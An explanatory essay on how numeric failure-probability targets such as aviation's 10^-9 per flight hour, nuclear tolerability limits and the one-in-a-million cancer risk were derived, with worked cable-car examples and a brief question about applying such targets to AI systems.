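# How numeric failure-probability targets in safety-critical fields were derived, and whether AI systems can have them

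## What is a failure-probability target, and what goes into deriving one?

A failure-probability target is a numerical upper limit on how often a specified failure may happen. Regulators and engineers set such limits for aircraft, nuclear power stations, chemical plants, railway signalling and spacecraft, where a single failure can kill many people and designers cannot wait for accidents to show whether a design is safe enough. In the best-known example, from civil aviation, a failure that would bring down an airliner should have a probability of about 10^-9 (one in a billion) per flight hour. Whether a general-purpose AI system (one built on a model that can do many kinds of task) can have such a target depends on whether anyone can derive one for it in the same way.

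To judge the aviation figure, a reader needs to know which failure it covers, why it is stated per hour, how many failures share the limit, how much harm someone decided to accept, and which causes the calculation includes. The current US wording is in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on how a manufacturer can show that an aircraft's systems comply with the safety rules. The guidance applies the figure to each catastrophic failure condition separately. A failure condition is a specified effect on the aircraft that one or more failures can cause, and it is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. So 10^-9 does not limit the crash rate of airliners or the rate at which parts break. The limit is also approximate, because the guidance sets it at "on the order of" 10^-9, and the FAA explains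 that a calculated value up to three times higher could still pass.

### Rates, demands, missions and years

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of time. If the rate is a constant λ per hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

which is very nearly λt as long as λt is small. Take the emergency brake of a cable car, and suppose that such brakes break down at a constant rate of 10^-5 per hour. The probability of a breakdown during a ten-hour day, which is the brake's mission, is 10^-4. Over a year of 2,000 operating hours it is 0.0198, hardly different from the 0.02 that plain multiplication gives. Over 100,000 hours multiplication gives 1, as if a breakdown were certain, while the formula gives 0.63.

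The brake is idle nearly all the time, so measuring how often it fails to stop a runaway car requires a probability per demand, which none of these figures gives. Suppose a crew tests the brake every 2,000 hours and repairs any fault. A fault that arises between tests stays hidden for 1,000 hours on average. At 10^-5 faults per hour, the chance that the brake is dead when the car needs it is about 10^-5 × 1,000, or 0.01. If each car needs its brake once in ten years, a runaway with a dead brake happens 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year per car. Dividing by the 2,000 hours a car runs each year gives 5 × 10^-7 per operating hour. Both 0.01 per demand and 5 × 10^-7 per operating hour are correct for the same brake, though the numbers differ by a factor of 20,000.

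These conversions assume a constant failure rate, but new equipment often fails more in its first weeks, and old equipment fails more as it wears out. The FAA therefore asks for estimates of the mature rate, which applies after the early failures and before parts start to wear out. It expects manufacturers to set replacement times for parts that would otherwise stay in service past that period.

Industries differ in their choice of unit. The USAF Center of Excellence for Airworthiness, the US Air Force's airworthiness office, defines the probability of a mishap per flying hour or per sortie. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers hours, arguing that time of exposure to risk relates best to people's lives. The choice can decide whether a design passes. Suppose a fault matters only at landing and has a probability of 10^-8 on each ten-hour flight. Averaged over the flight, that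 is 10^-9 per hour, which meets a limit of 10^-9 per hour even though the hours of cruise don't make the landing safer. The FAA doesn't allow this averaging. For a failure condition confined to one phase of flight, the manufacturer must divide the probability per flight by one hour, whatever the flight's real length, so this fault comes to 10^-8 per hour and fails.

### Exposure and the two ways of counting harm

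Exposure is the amount of use over which failures can occur, measured in flight hours, reactor-years, journeys or queries. (The FAA uses "exposure time" more narrowly, for the interval between one moment when an item is known to work and the next. For the brake, this is the 2,000 hours between tests.) A target needs a forecast of exposure because it is meant to govern equipment that has not yet entered service. For example, the FAA defines average probability per flight hour as the number of times a failure condition is predicted to occur in the whole life of all aeroplanes of a type, divided by the hours those aeroplanes are expected to fly.

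A target must also specify the harm. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* reports that IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A failure-probability target fixes the severity by naming an event, then limits only the probability. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), likewise states that a risk can never be reduced to a single quantity, because the probability means nothing until the event is specified.

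Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills a particular exposed person. HSE puts the British figure for lightning at 1 in 10 million, which would be about five deaths a year in a population of 50 million. That figure is an average, so a person's actual risk depends on where they live and how they spend their time. Individual risk does not depend on how many other people are exposed. *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria*, a guide by the process-safety consultancy Primatech, gives the example of two operators who work in the same spot. Each has the same individual risk as one operator working there alone, but the risk to the group is higher.

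Societal risk is the frequency of accidents that kill many people, counted over the whole population. HSE's example is chemical accidents that kill 100 or more people, which at the time happened about once every four years worldwide. HSE would ideally measure societal risk with a full table of possible outcomes and their probabilities, including injuries, contaminated land and harm to later generations. Nearly every numerical target simplifies that table to a single frequency for a single size of accident.

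### The derivation

The common derivation has four steps. Someone chooses a tolerable amount of harm from the activity, on grounds that differ from field to field. Someone measures or forecasts the exposure. Dividing the harm by the exposure gives an overall limit per unit of use. The last step is apportionment, the division of that limit among the ways in which the system can fail. With equal shares,

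T = H / (E × n)

where H is the tolerable number of accidents per year, E is the exposure in hours per year, n is the number of failure conditions that can cause the accident, and T is the target for each condition, per hour. H / E by itself is the overall limit. Where the shares are unequal, each condition gets a fraction w of H / E in place of 1/n, and the fractions must add up to no more than 1. They can add up to less, if the designer wants to hold something back for causes that nobody has thought of.

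For example, an invented fleet has 1,000 cable cars, each running 2,000 hours a year. Its regulator will tolerate one fatal accident in 50 years, and its engineers count 20 failure conditions that could cause one. Then H is 1/50, or 0.02 accidents per year, and E is 1,000 × 2,000, or 2 million car-hours per year. The overall limit is H/E = 0.02 / 2,000,000 = 10^-8 per hour. Dividing that equally among the 20 failure conditions gives each a limit of 5 × 10^-10 per hour.

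A runaway with a dead emergency brake is one of the 20, so its target is 5 × 10^-10 per hour. With the brake described above, it would happen at 5 × 10^-7 per hour, a thousand times too often. Over a 2,000-hour year, the target allows a one-in-a-million chance of this accident. Since each car needs its emergency brake once in ten years, the brake may fail no more than once in every 100,000 times it is needed. Testing the brake more often, adding a second brake or preventing some of the runaways would all reduce the accident rate.

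The arithmetic is easy, but none of its inputs is calculated. The 50 years is a choice, the 2 million hours is a forecast that a busy season can make wrong, and the 20 is an assumption, made when the design may not be detailed enough for anyone to list its failure conditions. Errors in these inputs carry through to the result. If the fleet really has 60 failure conditions, each just meeting its target, the operator should expect a fatal accident about every 17 years. Aviation's own calculation, as the International Federation of Airworthiness sets it out, has the same form. It divides 10^-7 per hour for all systems together by an assumed 100 failure conditions, which gives 10^-9 for each.

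The same limit also implies different risks for different people. If a fatal accident kills everyone in the car, a visitor who rides for 20 hours a year at the overall limit of 10^-8 per hour has an individual risk of 1 in 5 million a year, about twice HSE's figure for lightning. An attendant who rides for 1,000 hours a year has a risk of 1 in 100,000. If the fleet grows to 10,000 cars with the same rate per hour, neither person's risk changes, but the country has a fatal accident every five years instead of every 50. Keeping the societal risk at its previous level would require cutting every target by a factor of ten.

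In 1988 HSE concluded that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, from any reactor in a whole programme, would be just tolerable. Divided equally among 20 reactors, that would allow each reactor one such accident in 200,000 years. By its 1992 revision, HSE had doubts about fixing the number of reactors in a future programme, because nobody knew the risks of future designs and decisions on new stations would come one at a time, perhaps from competing companies. It therefore settled on a limit for each plant. This is easier to apply to a licence application, but it allows the total national risk to rise with each new plant.

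### Random and systematic failure

Whether anyone can show that a design meets its target depends on how it fails. A random failure comes from wear or chance in hardware. Nobody can predict when a given brake cable will snap, but records of many similar cables give a failure rate, which is enough for the calculations above. A systematic failure comes from an error in specification, design or software, and it recurs whenever its triggering conditions recur. If the designer of the brake overlooked ice on the cable, every brake in the fleet has that defect from its first day, and all of them will fail in the first hard frost.

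The difference matters most where a design relies on duplication. If two brakes each have an independent 0.01 chance of having failed from wear when they are needed, both will have failed in roughly one in 10,000 demands. But the second brake gives no added protection against the icing error. The FAA therefore treats any set of failures that a manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and rules, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. For errors in requirements and design, it relies mainly on disciplined development and checking.

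The boundary between the two classes is less settled than the standards suggest. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a drilling-industry glossary entry, counts human slips from tiredness, stress or inattention as random failures, whose rate may be predictable. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew or maintenance errors. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the distinction itself "very misleading", since software must also be treated probabilistically. That seems right but incomplete. The icing error is fixed in the design, but the date of the first hard frost is not, so an engineer can sensibly speak of the probability that the brakes fail this year. However, the engineer has no set of earlier brakes with the same undiscovered error from which to estimate that probability.

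### Goal, design criterion, prediction

A number such as 1 in 1,000 per year can be a design criterion, a prediction or a goal for a whole activity, and HSE gives an example of each. The specification of the Thames Barrier, which protects London from tidal floods, required the chance of a freak tide overtopping it to be less than 1 in 1,000 per year. This is a design criterion because it sets how good one structure or function must be. The predicted yearly chance of an aircraft crash killing 500 or more people in Britain was also 1 in 1,000, but nobody had required that figure or designed to it. HSE then suggested that 1 in 1,000 could perhaps serve as the largest calculated chance of a major accident that society is prepared to tolerate, which makes it a goal for a whole activity.

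For the cable cars, the goal is one fatal accident in 50 years and the criterion is 5 × 10^-10 per hour. Neither is a prediction. A fleet that exactly met the limit would still have about a 10% chance of a fatal accident within its first five years, and a 26% chance of two or more within 50, so an early accident would not prove that the engineers had missed the target. The calculation also omits causes that have no usable rate, which makes the real fleet more dangerous than calculated. On the other hand, HSE notes that estimates based on engineering judgement may overstate a risk because engineers customarily build in pessimism.

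The FAA uses its numbers to assess "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, and says they "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". Multiplying 10^-9 by the number of failure conditions and the hours flown will not forecast crashes. A calculated probability of 10^-9 also does not establish compliance if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

A criterion this strict is also far easier to state than to check. If the cable cars only just met it, each of their 20 failure conditions would occur once in 1,000 years across the entire fleet, so decades without such a failure would be little evidence that the design met it. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* argues that anyone who states a numeric safety requirement should also rigorously demonstrate that the system meets it, and adds that such demonstrations are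 not usually supplied for software in the most critical roles.

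## Where do figures for tolerable risk come from?

Regulators and researchers have based H, the tolerable number of accidents per year, on four things: the risks people already bear, the accident record of the technology, the cost of making it safer, and a public or political decision. Many figures use more than one of these.

Comparison with existing risks suited the early nuclear industry, which had little accident record of its own. In 1967 Adams and Stone, of Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, pointed out that the yearly chance of dying differs between England, Wales, Scotland and Ireland. They argued that a reactor's added risk would be acceptable if it was smaller than those differences. Griesmeyer and Okrent's *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* reports that this limit would shorten a neighbour's life expectancy by about six days on average over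 a plant's 30-year life. It adds that the people killed would lose much more than this and everyone else would lose nothing. The US nuclear safety goals are also based on comparison, as is the railway principle of minimum endogenous mortality, which starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die.

In 1975, Bowen derived a limit on risk by comparing it with the benefits of industry. British life expectancy was rising by about 0.05 years (18 days) every year, and he credited the rise to society's investment in industry as a whole. On that basis he chose 10^-5 per year as a reasonable limit on any individual's risk of death from a single facility. Someone who bears that risk for 70 years, and would lose 35 years on average if it killed them, loses 10^-5 × 70 × 35 = 0.0245 years of life expectancy, or nine days, about half of one year's gain. But Bowen later indicated that something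 like 10^-4 might be more practical for people living near a large chemical plant. At that level the loss is about 90 days, five times the yearly gain.

When a technology has a long accident record, regulators can start from the accident rate it has already achieved, as they did in aviation. A new technology has no such record, but its designers can use that of a competing technology. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, counted about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional power station and used that figure as a criterion for nuclear ones. This assumes that the public had weighed those deaths against the benefit of the electricity and judged them acceptable.

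### Revealed and stated preferences

Starr's 1969 paper in *Science*, "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", turned that assumption into a general method based on revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from their recorded choices. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote Starr's two assumptions, that national accident records show consistent patterns and that the preferences behind them last long enough to predict future preferences.

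Starr plotted miners' accident rates against their wages, then plotted the risks of several activities against their estimated benefits in money. He concluded that people will accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that people judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease, and that acceptable risk grows roughly as the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much to people can be about eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

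Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to Starr's data and got different results. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8 power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit allowed about three and a half times the risk. For involuntary activities, risk rose with roughly the sixth power of the benefit, so doubling it allowed about 64 times the risk. The two curves cross, so no single ratio separates voluntary from involuntary risk. Starr's involuntary curve had only four points (motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards), and he had assigned natural hazards an arbitrary benefit. Whether driving and flying are involuntary is also debatable.

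The estimates of benefit were just as unreliable. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person by estimating the national income that would be lost without it, while Otway and Cohen used the output of the utility industry and got about $100. Under the cube rule, this tenfold disagreement changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, as much as the supposed gap between voluntary and involuntary risks. Otway and Cohen admit that so few data points do not justify their own curves either. They still think that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk matter to people. That is plausible, but the data do not support a factor of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risks.

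In a 1978 study, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues examined stated preferences, the answers people give when asked directly. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The respondents saw little systematic relation between existing risks and benefits, and generally thought the risks were too high. But the levels of risk they said they would accept did rise with benefit. These results support Starr's idea that people will tolerate more risk for a greater benefit, but undermine his assumption that existing risks already reflect that trade-off.

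A survey of 76 members of one organisation can't set a national limit. Griesmeyer and Okrent also warn that the form and order of the questions may strongly influence the answers. They review research which found that experts have biases too, particularly towards underestimating risk, so asking experts instead is not a simple remedy.

### Farmer's curve and aversion to large accidents

An average number of deaths per year does not distinguish one disaster from many small accidents. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British specialist in reactor safety, proposed a criterion of fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year and a way to treat large accidents separately. He drew a line on a graph to show the highest acceptable frequency for each size of accident. He measured size by the radioactivity, in curies, of the iodine-131 released. Iodine-131 is a volatile product of nuclear fission. A designer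 could plot each possible accident and see whether it fell below the line. Engineers call this kind of graph a frequency-consequence curve.

A straight line on such a graph, with logarithmic scales on both axes, has the form

f = k / C^a

where f is the highest acceptable frequency, C is the size of the release, k is a constant that sets the height of the line, and a is its steepness. Take two invented accidents, one releasing 1,000 curies and the other 100,000, and suppose that the line allows the smaller one once in 1,000 years. If a is 1, the larger accident must be 100 times rarer, or once in 100,000 years. Each accident then releases 1 curie per year on average, so the line treats them as equally serious. Farmer's line had a steepness of 1.5, which would make the larger accident 1,000 times rarer, or once in a million years. Its average release falls to 0.1 curies per year. That further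 factor of ten expresses an aversion to large accidents beyond what their size alone would justify.

The line applies to each accident separately, so a reactor with 50 possible accidents just below it would be far more dangerous than a reactor with two. Farmer expected only a few accidents to come near the line. Later British papers changed the steepness to 1 and added up the total risk by grouping accidents into tenfold bands of release. At a steepness of 1, every band contributes the same average release, so the total grows with each larger band included, and the analyst must choose a largest release to count. At 1.5, each band contributes less than a third as much as the band below it, and the total stays under one and a half times the contribution of the smallest band.

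Curies are also only a proxy for harm. The same release will hurt more people near a city than on an empty coast, so the number of deaths that a limit in curies allows depends on the site.

Bowen opposed stricter frequency limits for potential disasters because designers would struggle to show that their plants met them. He preferred to keep the same limit and demand high confidence, perhaps 99%, that the plant complied. He argued that after a disaster it would be hard to tell whether society had been unlucky or had trusted an analysis that greatly underestimated the risk.

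### Tolerable risk and reasonable cost

Britain's HSE combines fixed limits with a test of cost. Its tolerability framework, which it published for nuclear power in 1988 and later extended to other industries, divides risks into three bands. HSE considers a risk above an upper limit intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances, and a risk below a much lower limit broadly acceptable. Whoever creates a risk between the two limits must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The upper limit is higher for workers than for the public. HSE uses "tolerable" to mean that people will live with a risk for the sake of a benefit as long as someone keeps it under control, not that they are content with it.

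In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a death in a mine, the Court of Appeal interpreted "reasonably practicable" to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose the fleet of 1,000 cable cars has one fatal accident every 50 years, killing ten people, and a new brake would halve the rate. Over 30 years the brake would prevent three deaths. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £6 million, or £6,000 per car. The operator must fit a brake that costs £5,000 per car. It probably has to fit one that costs £10,000 too, because a cost somewhat above the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. It could reasonably refuse to fit one that costs £200,000.

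ALARP therefore gives no permanent number. If the price of the £200,000 brake falls to £5,000, the tolerable risk falls too, even if attitudes to danger haven't changed. The limits at the top and bottom of the band need some other justification. For its suggested ceiling on major accidents, HSE drew on earlier figures for the Thames Barrier and aircraft crashes.

### One in a million

US rules on food and the environment often use a risk of one in a million, or 10^-6. This is usually the added chance of developing cancer from a lifetime's exposure to a substance. Spread over 70 years, it is about 1.4 × 10^-8 per year, so a yearly limit of one in a million would be 70 times looser.

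Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, tried to find out where the one-in-a-million figure came from. She was a toxicology consultant arguing against the figure, which she thought was wasting billions of dollars. But her survey was wide, covering federal and state agencies, environmental groups and two former heads of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). No official she contacted at an agency using the figure knew its basis, and one person thought it was the chance of being hit by lightning.

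She traced it to a food scare in 1959, when traces of a cancer-causing weedkiller turned up in cranberries shortly before Thanksgiving. The government asked the National Cancer Institute to help decide which levels of such substances were safe. In 1961 Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan responded with a paper on safety testing in animals. They needed a definition of "safe", so they assumed a one in 100 million chance of cancer. When asked about the figure, Mantel said, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

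The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a figure of one in 100 million in 1973 for residues of cancer-causing animal drugs in meat, then relaxed it to one in a million in the final rule of 1977. Mantel's remark therefore describes the predecessor of the modern figure. Kelly does not explain the hundredfold change. The FDA called a risk of one in a million "essentially zero", meaning that regulators need not look into it further, but said that this did not define an acceptable level of residue.

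Lawyers call this kind of threshold *de minimis*, from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007) describes such thresholds as widespread in US risk regulation. Kelly found that many agencies had come to treat 10^-6 as a target for cleaning up hazardous waste, although a threshold for ignoring a risk does not imply that every larger risk is unacceptable. The EPA's 1990 rules for waste sites were more flexible, giving 10^-6 to 10^-4 as the generally acceptable range and making 10^-6 a "point of departure" for deciding on each site. New Jersey's policy for waste incinerators resembled HSE's three bands. It called added risks below one in a million negligible and those above one in 10,000 unacceptable, and left those in between to case-by-case judgement.

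Travis and colleagues examined 132 federal decisions and concluded that regulators had in practice accepted a risk of about 10^-4, a hundred times higher than the famous 10^-6. This approach applies Starr's method to regulators and has the same weakness, because a record of which risks the government left in place doesn't establish that it was right to leave them.

### From "accepted" to "acceptable"

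Griesmeyer and Okrent reject the assumptions that people accepted whatever risks existed and were well informed about them, both of which are needed to infer preferences from past risks. The level of a risk also depends on how much it costs to control and on the relative political power of those who benefit from it and those who bear the danger. Miners may take dangerous jobs because their town offers no other work, so a high death rate among them doesn't necessarily show that they find the risk acceptable.

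Whether a risk is tolerable depends partly on whether the person exposed to it has consented. Suppose that a frequent visitor, an attendant and a person who lives under the cable each face a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year from the cable cars. The visitor can take the footpath instead. The attendant is paid for work that carries the risk, though giving up the job may be hard. The resident may never have agreed to the risk, and benefits only if the cable car benefits the village. A limit based on risks that skiers or climbers choose to take is therefore a poor guide to how much risk a regulator may impose on the resident.

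Individual consent is often impossible, because nobody can say in advance who will die of a cancer caused by a reactor accident. Bowen instead proposed balancing risk and benefit across the whole of society, but some people can be worse off even when society benefits overall. Griesmeyer and Okrent give the example of power stations that burn fossil fuel, where building taller chimneys cost less per unit of local health benefit than cleaning the smoke. However, taller chimneys kept the sulphur in the air for longer, and it fell as acid rain far away, where it could affect more people.

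*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) explains that Starr described a way of valuing harm in which disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Farmer's steep line gives extra weight to harm concentrated in one accident, and Starr's scale to harm concentrated in one person. A regulator could reasonably want both weightings, but neither can be derived from the accident statistics.

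Several sources hold that technical specialists should not decide on their own how much risk is tolerable. According to Khlaaf and West, Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk. The Open University similarly says that scientists should measure and explain risks, but that society as a whole should decide what is tolerable, with no group entitled to a greater say. Adams and Stone also considered their numerical limit a matter for government. Yet specialists have often proposed the numbers themselves. Starr recommended an upper bound of 10^-4 deaths per person per year for nuclear power, arguing that people normally accept that much risk in daily life. For AI, Khlaaf and West argue that companies and AI safety organisations are setting risk tolerances without public agreement.

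The public does not necessarily decide a risk figure when a regulator invites comment on it. When the FDA proposed its threshold for "essentially zero" risk, it asked for views on the number and received two comments on the proposed rules.

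## How did aviation arrive at 10^-9 per flight hour?

Early airworthiness rules required specific design features. For example, a history of the rules in the aviation magazine Vertical quotes one that required guards on chain sprockets to stop the chain from jamming. This approach suited aircraft whose systems were simple and separate, so that a failure in one rarely endangered another. Automatic landing systems, which arrived in the early 1960s, had too many interfaces and dependencies for this approach, and Concorde added more. Regulators began to set limits on how often a dangerous failure could happen, and left designers to show by analysis and tests that they had met them.

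### The Concorde calculation

In an appendix to its 2024 guidance, the FAA explains where the limit for airliners came from. In the 1960s, British regulators working on the standard for Concorde put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours, or 10^-6. They estimated that roughly 10% of severe accidents resulted from the design of aircraft systems. Multiplying the two gives 10^-7 per flight hour, and they reasoned that Concorde's systems together should cause a severe accident less often than that.

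The Concorde standard set numerical limits for less severe failure conditions, but for catastrophic ones it limited only their total probability, not the probability of each one. The regulators' overriding principle was that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure was.

A limit on the total is hard to enforce. The engineers designing the hydraulics can't know whether their system is good enough until everyone else has finished analysing theirs. During Concorde's certification, the regulators found that adding up every hazard was onerous and somewhat impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total:

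10^-6 × 0.1 / 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

In the general formula, H / E is 10^-7 and n is 100, which gives 10^-9 per flight hour. Britain put this target into its general airworthiness requirements, and the FAA adopted it with little change in 1982.

Only the first input, 10^-6, is based on accident records, and it is a round number. The 10% is a rough estimate, and the FAA calls the 100 failure conditions "theoretical". Dividing the total equally was also a choice. It lets engineers check each system on its own, but it ignores that some failures are much harder to prevent than others.

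Vertical gives different inputs for the same result. It puts the worldwide accident rate in the 1970s at about four per million flight hours, from all causes. Attributing 10% of those accidents to aircraft systems gives 4 × 10^-7 per hour, and regulators set the objective at 10^-7 because they wanted an improvement. If they had only wanted to keep risk from rising, the same steps would have given 4 × 10^-9 for each failure condition. The two starting rates may measure different things, since the FAA's figure is for severe accidents. But they differ by a factor of four and still lead to the same limit, which suggests that regulators wanted a suitable power of ten more than an exact result.

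### Once in the life of a fleet

A second justification appears in *Systematic Safety*, a 1982 book by E. Lloyd and W. Tye. *Difference between software reliability and astrology* (Ladkin, 2024), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes the passage. Lloyd and Tye wrote that catastrophic system failures "should virtually never occur in the whole fleet life". They imagined a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, which would take about 33 years to fly 10^7 hours in total. If there are 100 failure conditions, each with a probability of 10^-9 per hour, the total rate is 10^-7 per hour, and the fleet should expect one catastrophic failure in that time. Lloyd and Tye considered this close to "virtually never".

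That is a generous use of the phrase, because a fleet with one expected failure in 33 years has a 63% chance of at least one in that time. The phrase fits an individual failure condition much better, since each has only a 1% chance of occurring in 10^7 hours. According to MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, the target was originally intended to ensure that a given system failure had less than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophic accident in 10 million flight hours.

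The fleet-life argument looks more like a check on the number than its source. Lloyd and Tye start with the 10^-9 already in the requirements, multiply it by 100 and consider whether the result is rare enough. They published more than a decade after the work on the Concorde standard. If regulators had derived the limit from the life of a fleet, they would have needed a different limit for each type, because 1,000 aircraft fly ten times as many hours as 100. Koopman (2024), an automotive safety specialist writing in the same discussion, supposed that someone had made a quick calculation from fleet size and airframe life. Ladkin replied that the figure came from about three decades of experience after the Second World War. The FAA's circulars of 1982 and 1988 did not settle the matter. MathPages describes their quantitative guidance as two ambiguous sentences with no rationale.

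The check still matters because the regulation contains no number. It requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA defines as not anticipated to occur during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. The 10^-9 figure is a numerical version of that requirement, and Lloyd and Tye's example suggests that it was reasonable for a fleet of 100.

### The severity table and the ban on single failures

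The FAA sets looser limits for less severe failure conditions, and its "on the order of" allowance also depends on the class.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit for each condition, per flight hour | Highest value normally allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight increase in crew workload | 10^-3 | No calculation required |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 10^-5 | 2 × 10^-5 |
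| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10^-7 | 3 × 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10^-9 | 3 × 10^-9 |

The Concorde calculation accounts for only the last row. Each step up in severity divides the limit by 100, and the FAA does not derive that ratio. The limit for each hazardous condition is 10^-7, which was also the original British limit for all catastrophic conditions together.

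With this allowance, an aircraft with 100 catastrophic conditions at 3 × 10^-9 per hour each would have a total of 3 × 10^-7 per hour, three times what the British regulators had set aside for systems. The FAA may accept an even larger excess in particular cases, because many features of the analysis can affect a calculated probability this small.

An aircraft system must meet the numerical target and also have no single failure that would be catastrophic. The second requirement makes the calculation more credible. For a single part to have only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, it must fail no more than once in 10 billion hours, which nobody could confirm by testing. If an accident requires two parts to fail, each can fail as often as once in about 316,000 hours, and if it requires three, each can fail once in 10,000 hours. Engineers can hope to measure these higher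 rates from parts already in service. The figures come from MathPages' worked examples, which assume that the parts fail independently and all work at take-off.

A hidden fault undermines the assumption that every part works at take-off. If a manufacturer can't eliminate such a fault, the FAA accepts a design in which the fault's hourly rate times the hours it can stay hidden is at most 1/1,000. If the other part of the pair fails at most once in a million hours, the rate at which both fail is at most 10^-3 × 10^-6 = 10^-9 per hour, which meets the limit.

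### The same calculation for small aircraft

If accident records determine the limit, aircraft with a worse record should have a looser limit. In its 2011 guidance on small aeroplanes, the FAA does the same calculation as the British, but for single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds (2,700 kg). The calculation starts from fatal accidents in restricted visibility, because most of the potentially catastrophic failures in these aircraft involve the instruments that pilots need when they can't see outside.

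| Step | Airliners | Small single-engine aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per flight hour | 10^-6 | 10^-4 |
| Share attributed to systems | 10% | 10% |
| Limit for all systems together | 10^-7 | 10^-5 |
| Assumed catastrophic failure conditions | 100 | 10 |
| Limit for each condition | 10^-9 | 10^-6 |

The formula passes this test. The limit for a small aeroplane is 1,000 times looser because the accident rate contributes a factor of 100 and the smaller number of failure conditions contributes a factor of ten. The FAA says service history supports its assumption of ten failure conditions. Under the same rules, the limit is typically 10^-7 for multi-engine and turbine aeroplanes of up to 6,000 pounds, 10^-8 for heavier aeroplanes and 10^-9 for commuter aircraft. The FAA doesn't repeat the calculation for these classes. It says heavier aeroplanes have fewer fatal accidents per hour and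 that it based the limits on accident data, analysis and engineering judgement.

A calculation like this allows more risk because the safety record is already bad. Someone who flies in a light aircraft has not necessarily agreed to a limit 1,000 times looser than an airline passenger's. The FAA has a better argument for the looser limit, that a strict one can lead to more deaths. In earlier guidance, the FAA (1999) pointed out that terrain warnings and weather displays could prevent many accidents in small aircraft, but that they were prohibitively expensive and certification added to the cost. An owner who can't afford a terrain warning certified to a very strict standard may fly without one. This argument supports a looser limit, but it doesn't show that the limit should be 1,000 times looser.

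### What happens when the fleet grows

Lloyd and Tye's fleet of 100 aircraft is small by present standards. Ladkin gives rough figures of 434 Boeing 747s and 1,115 Boeing 787s in service, and between 11,000 and 12,000 Boeing 737s delivered. Not all the 737s still fly, and they span several generations with different systems, so the table below uses 10,000 as a round upper figure. The table keeps Lloyd and Tye's 3,000 hours a year per aircraft and their total of 10^-7 per hour for catastrophic system failures.

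| Fleet | Aircraft | Hours a year | Average time between catastrophic system failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd and Tye's example | 100 | 300,000 | 33 years |
| Boeing 747 | 434 | 1.3 million | 7.7 years |
| Boeing 787 | 1,115 | 3.3 million | 3 years |
| Boeing 737, upper figure | 10,000 | 30 million | 4 months |

Three catastrophic failures a year in one type would be far from "virtually never". A fleet of 5,000 aircraft would still have one every eight months. To restore the original interval of 33 years for a fleet of 10,000, the total would have to fall to 10^-9 per hour and the limit for each failure condition to 10^-11. Koopman reaches a similar conclusion, calling 10^-9 a "legacy number" that might easily be 10 to 100 times too permissive if the aim is to have no such failure in any aircraft of a type.

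These intervals show what the limit would permit if every aircraft had 100 catastrophic conditions and each only just met its target. Real fleets have probably had far fewer accidents from system failures than that. *Examples of Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, a draft guide from EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, counts 129 fatal accidents to large Western-built jets worldwide from 1990 to 2002, in 378.5 million flight hours. That is 3.4 × 10^-7 per hour from all causes, including pilot error, collisions and hostile attacks. At 10^-7 per hour, system failures alone would have caused about 38 accidents in those 13 years. If they caused 10% of the accidents, as the British regulators had estimated for an earlier period, the actual number was about 13.

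The accident rate was also falling by roughly 4.5% a year, and EUROCONTROL estimated that by 2004 it had reached 4.2 × 10^-7 per flight, or 2.3 × 10^-7 per hour given an average flight of 1.8 hours. If the decline had continued at that pace until 2025, the rate from all causes would have fallen to about 9 × 10^-8 per hour, slightly less than the old limit for systems alone. Repeating the British calculation from that rate would give a limit of about 10^-10 for each failure condition. This extends a 13-year trend by another 21 years, so it is only a rough indication of how outdated the original starting point may be.

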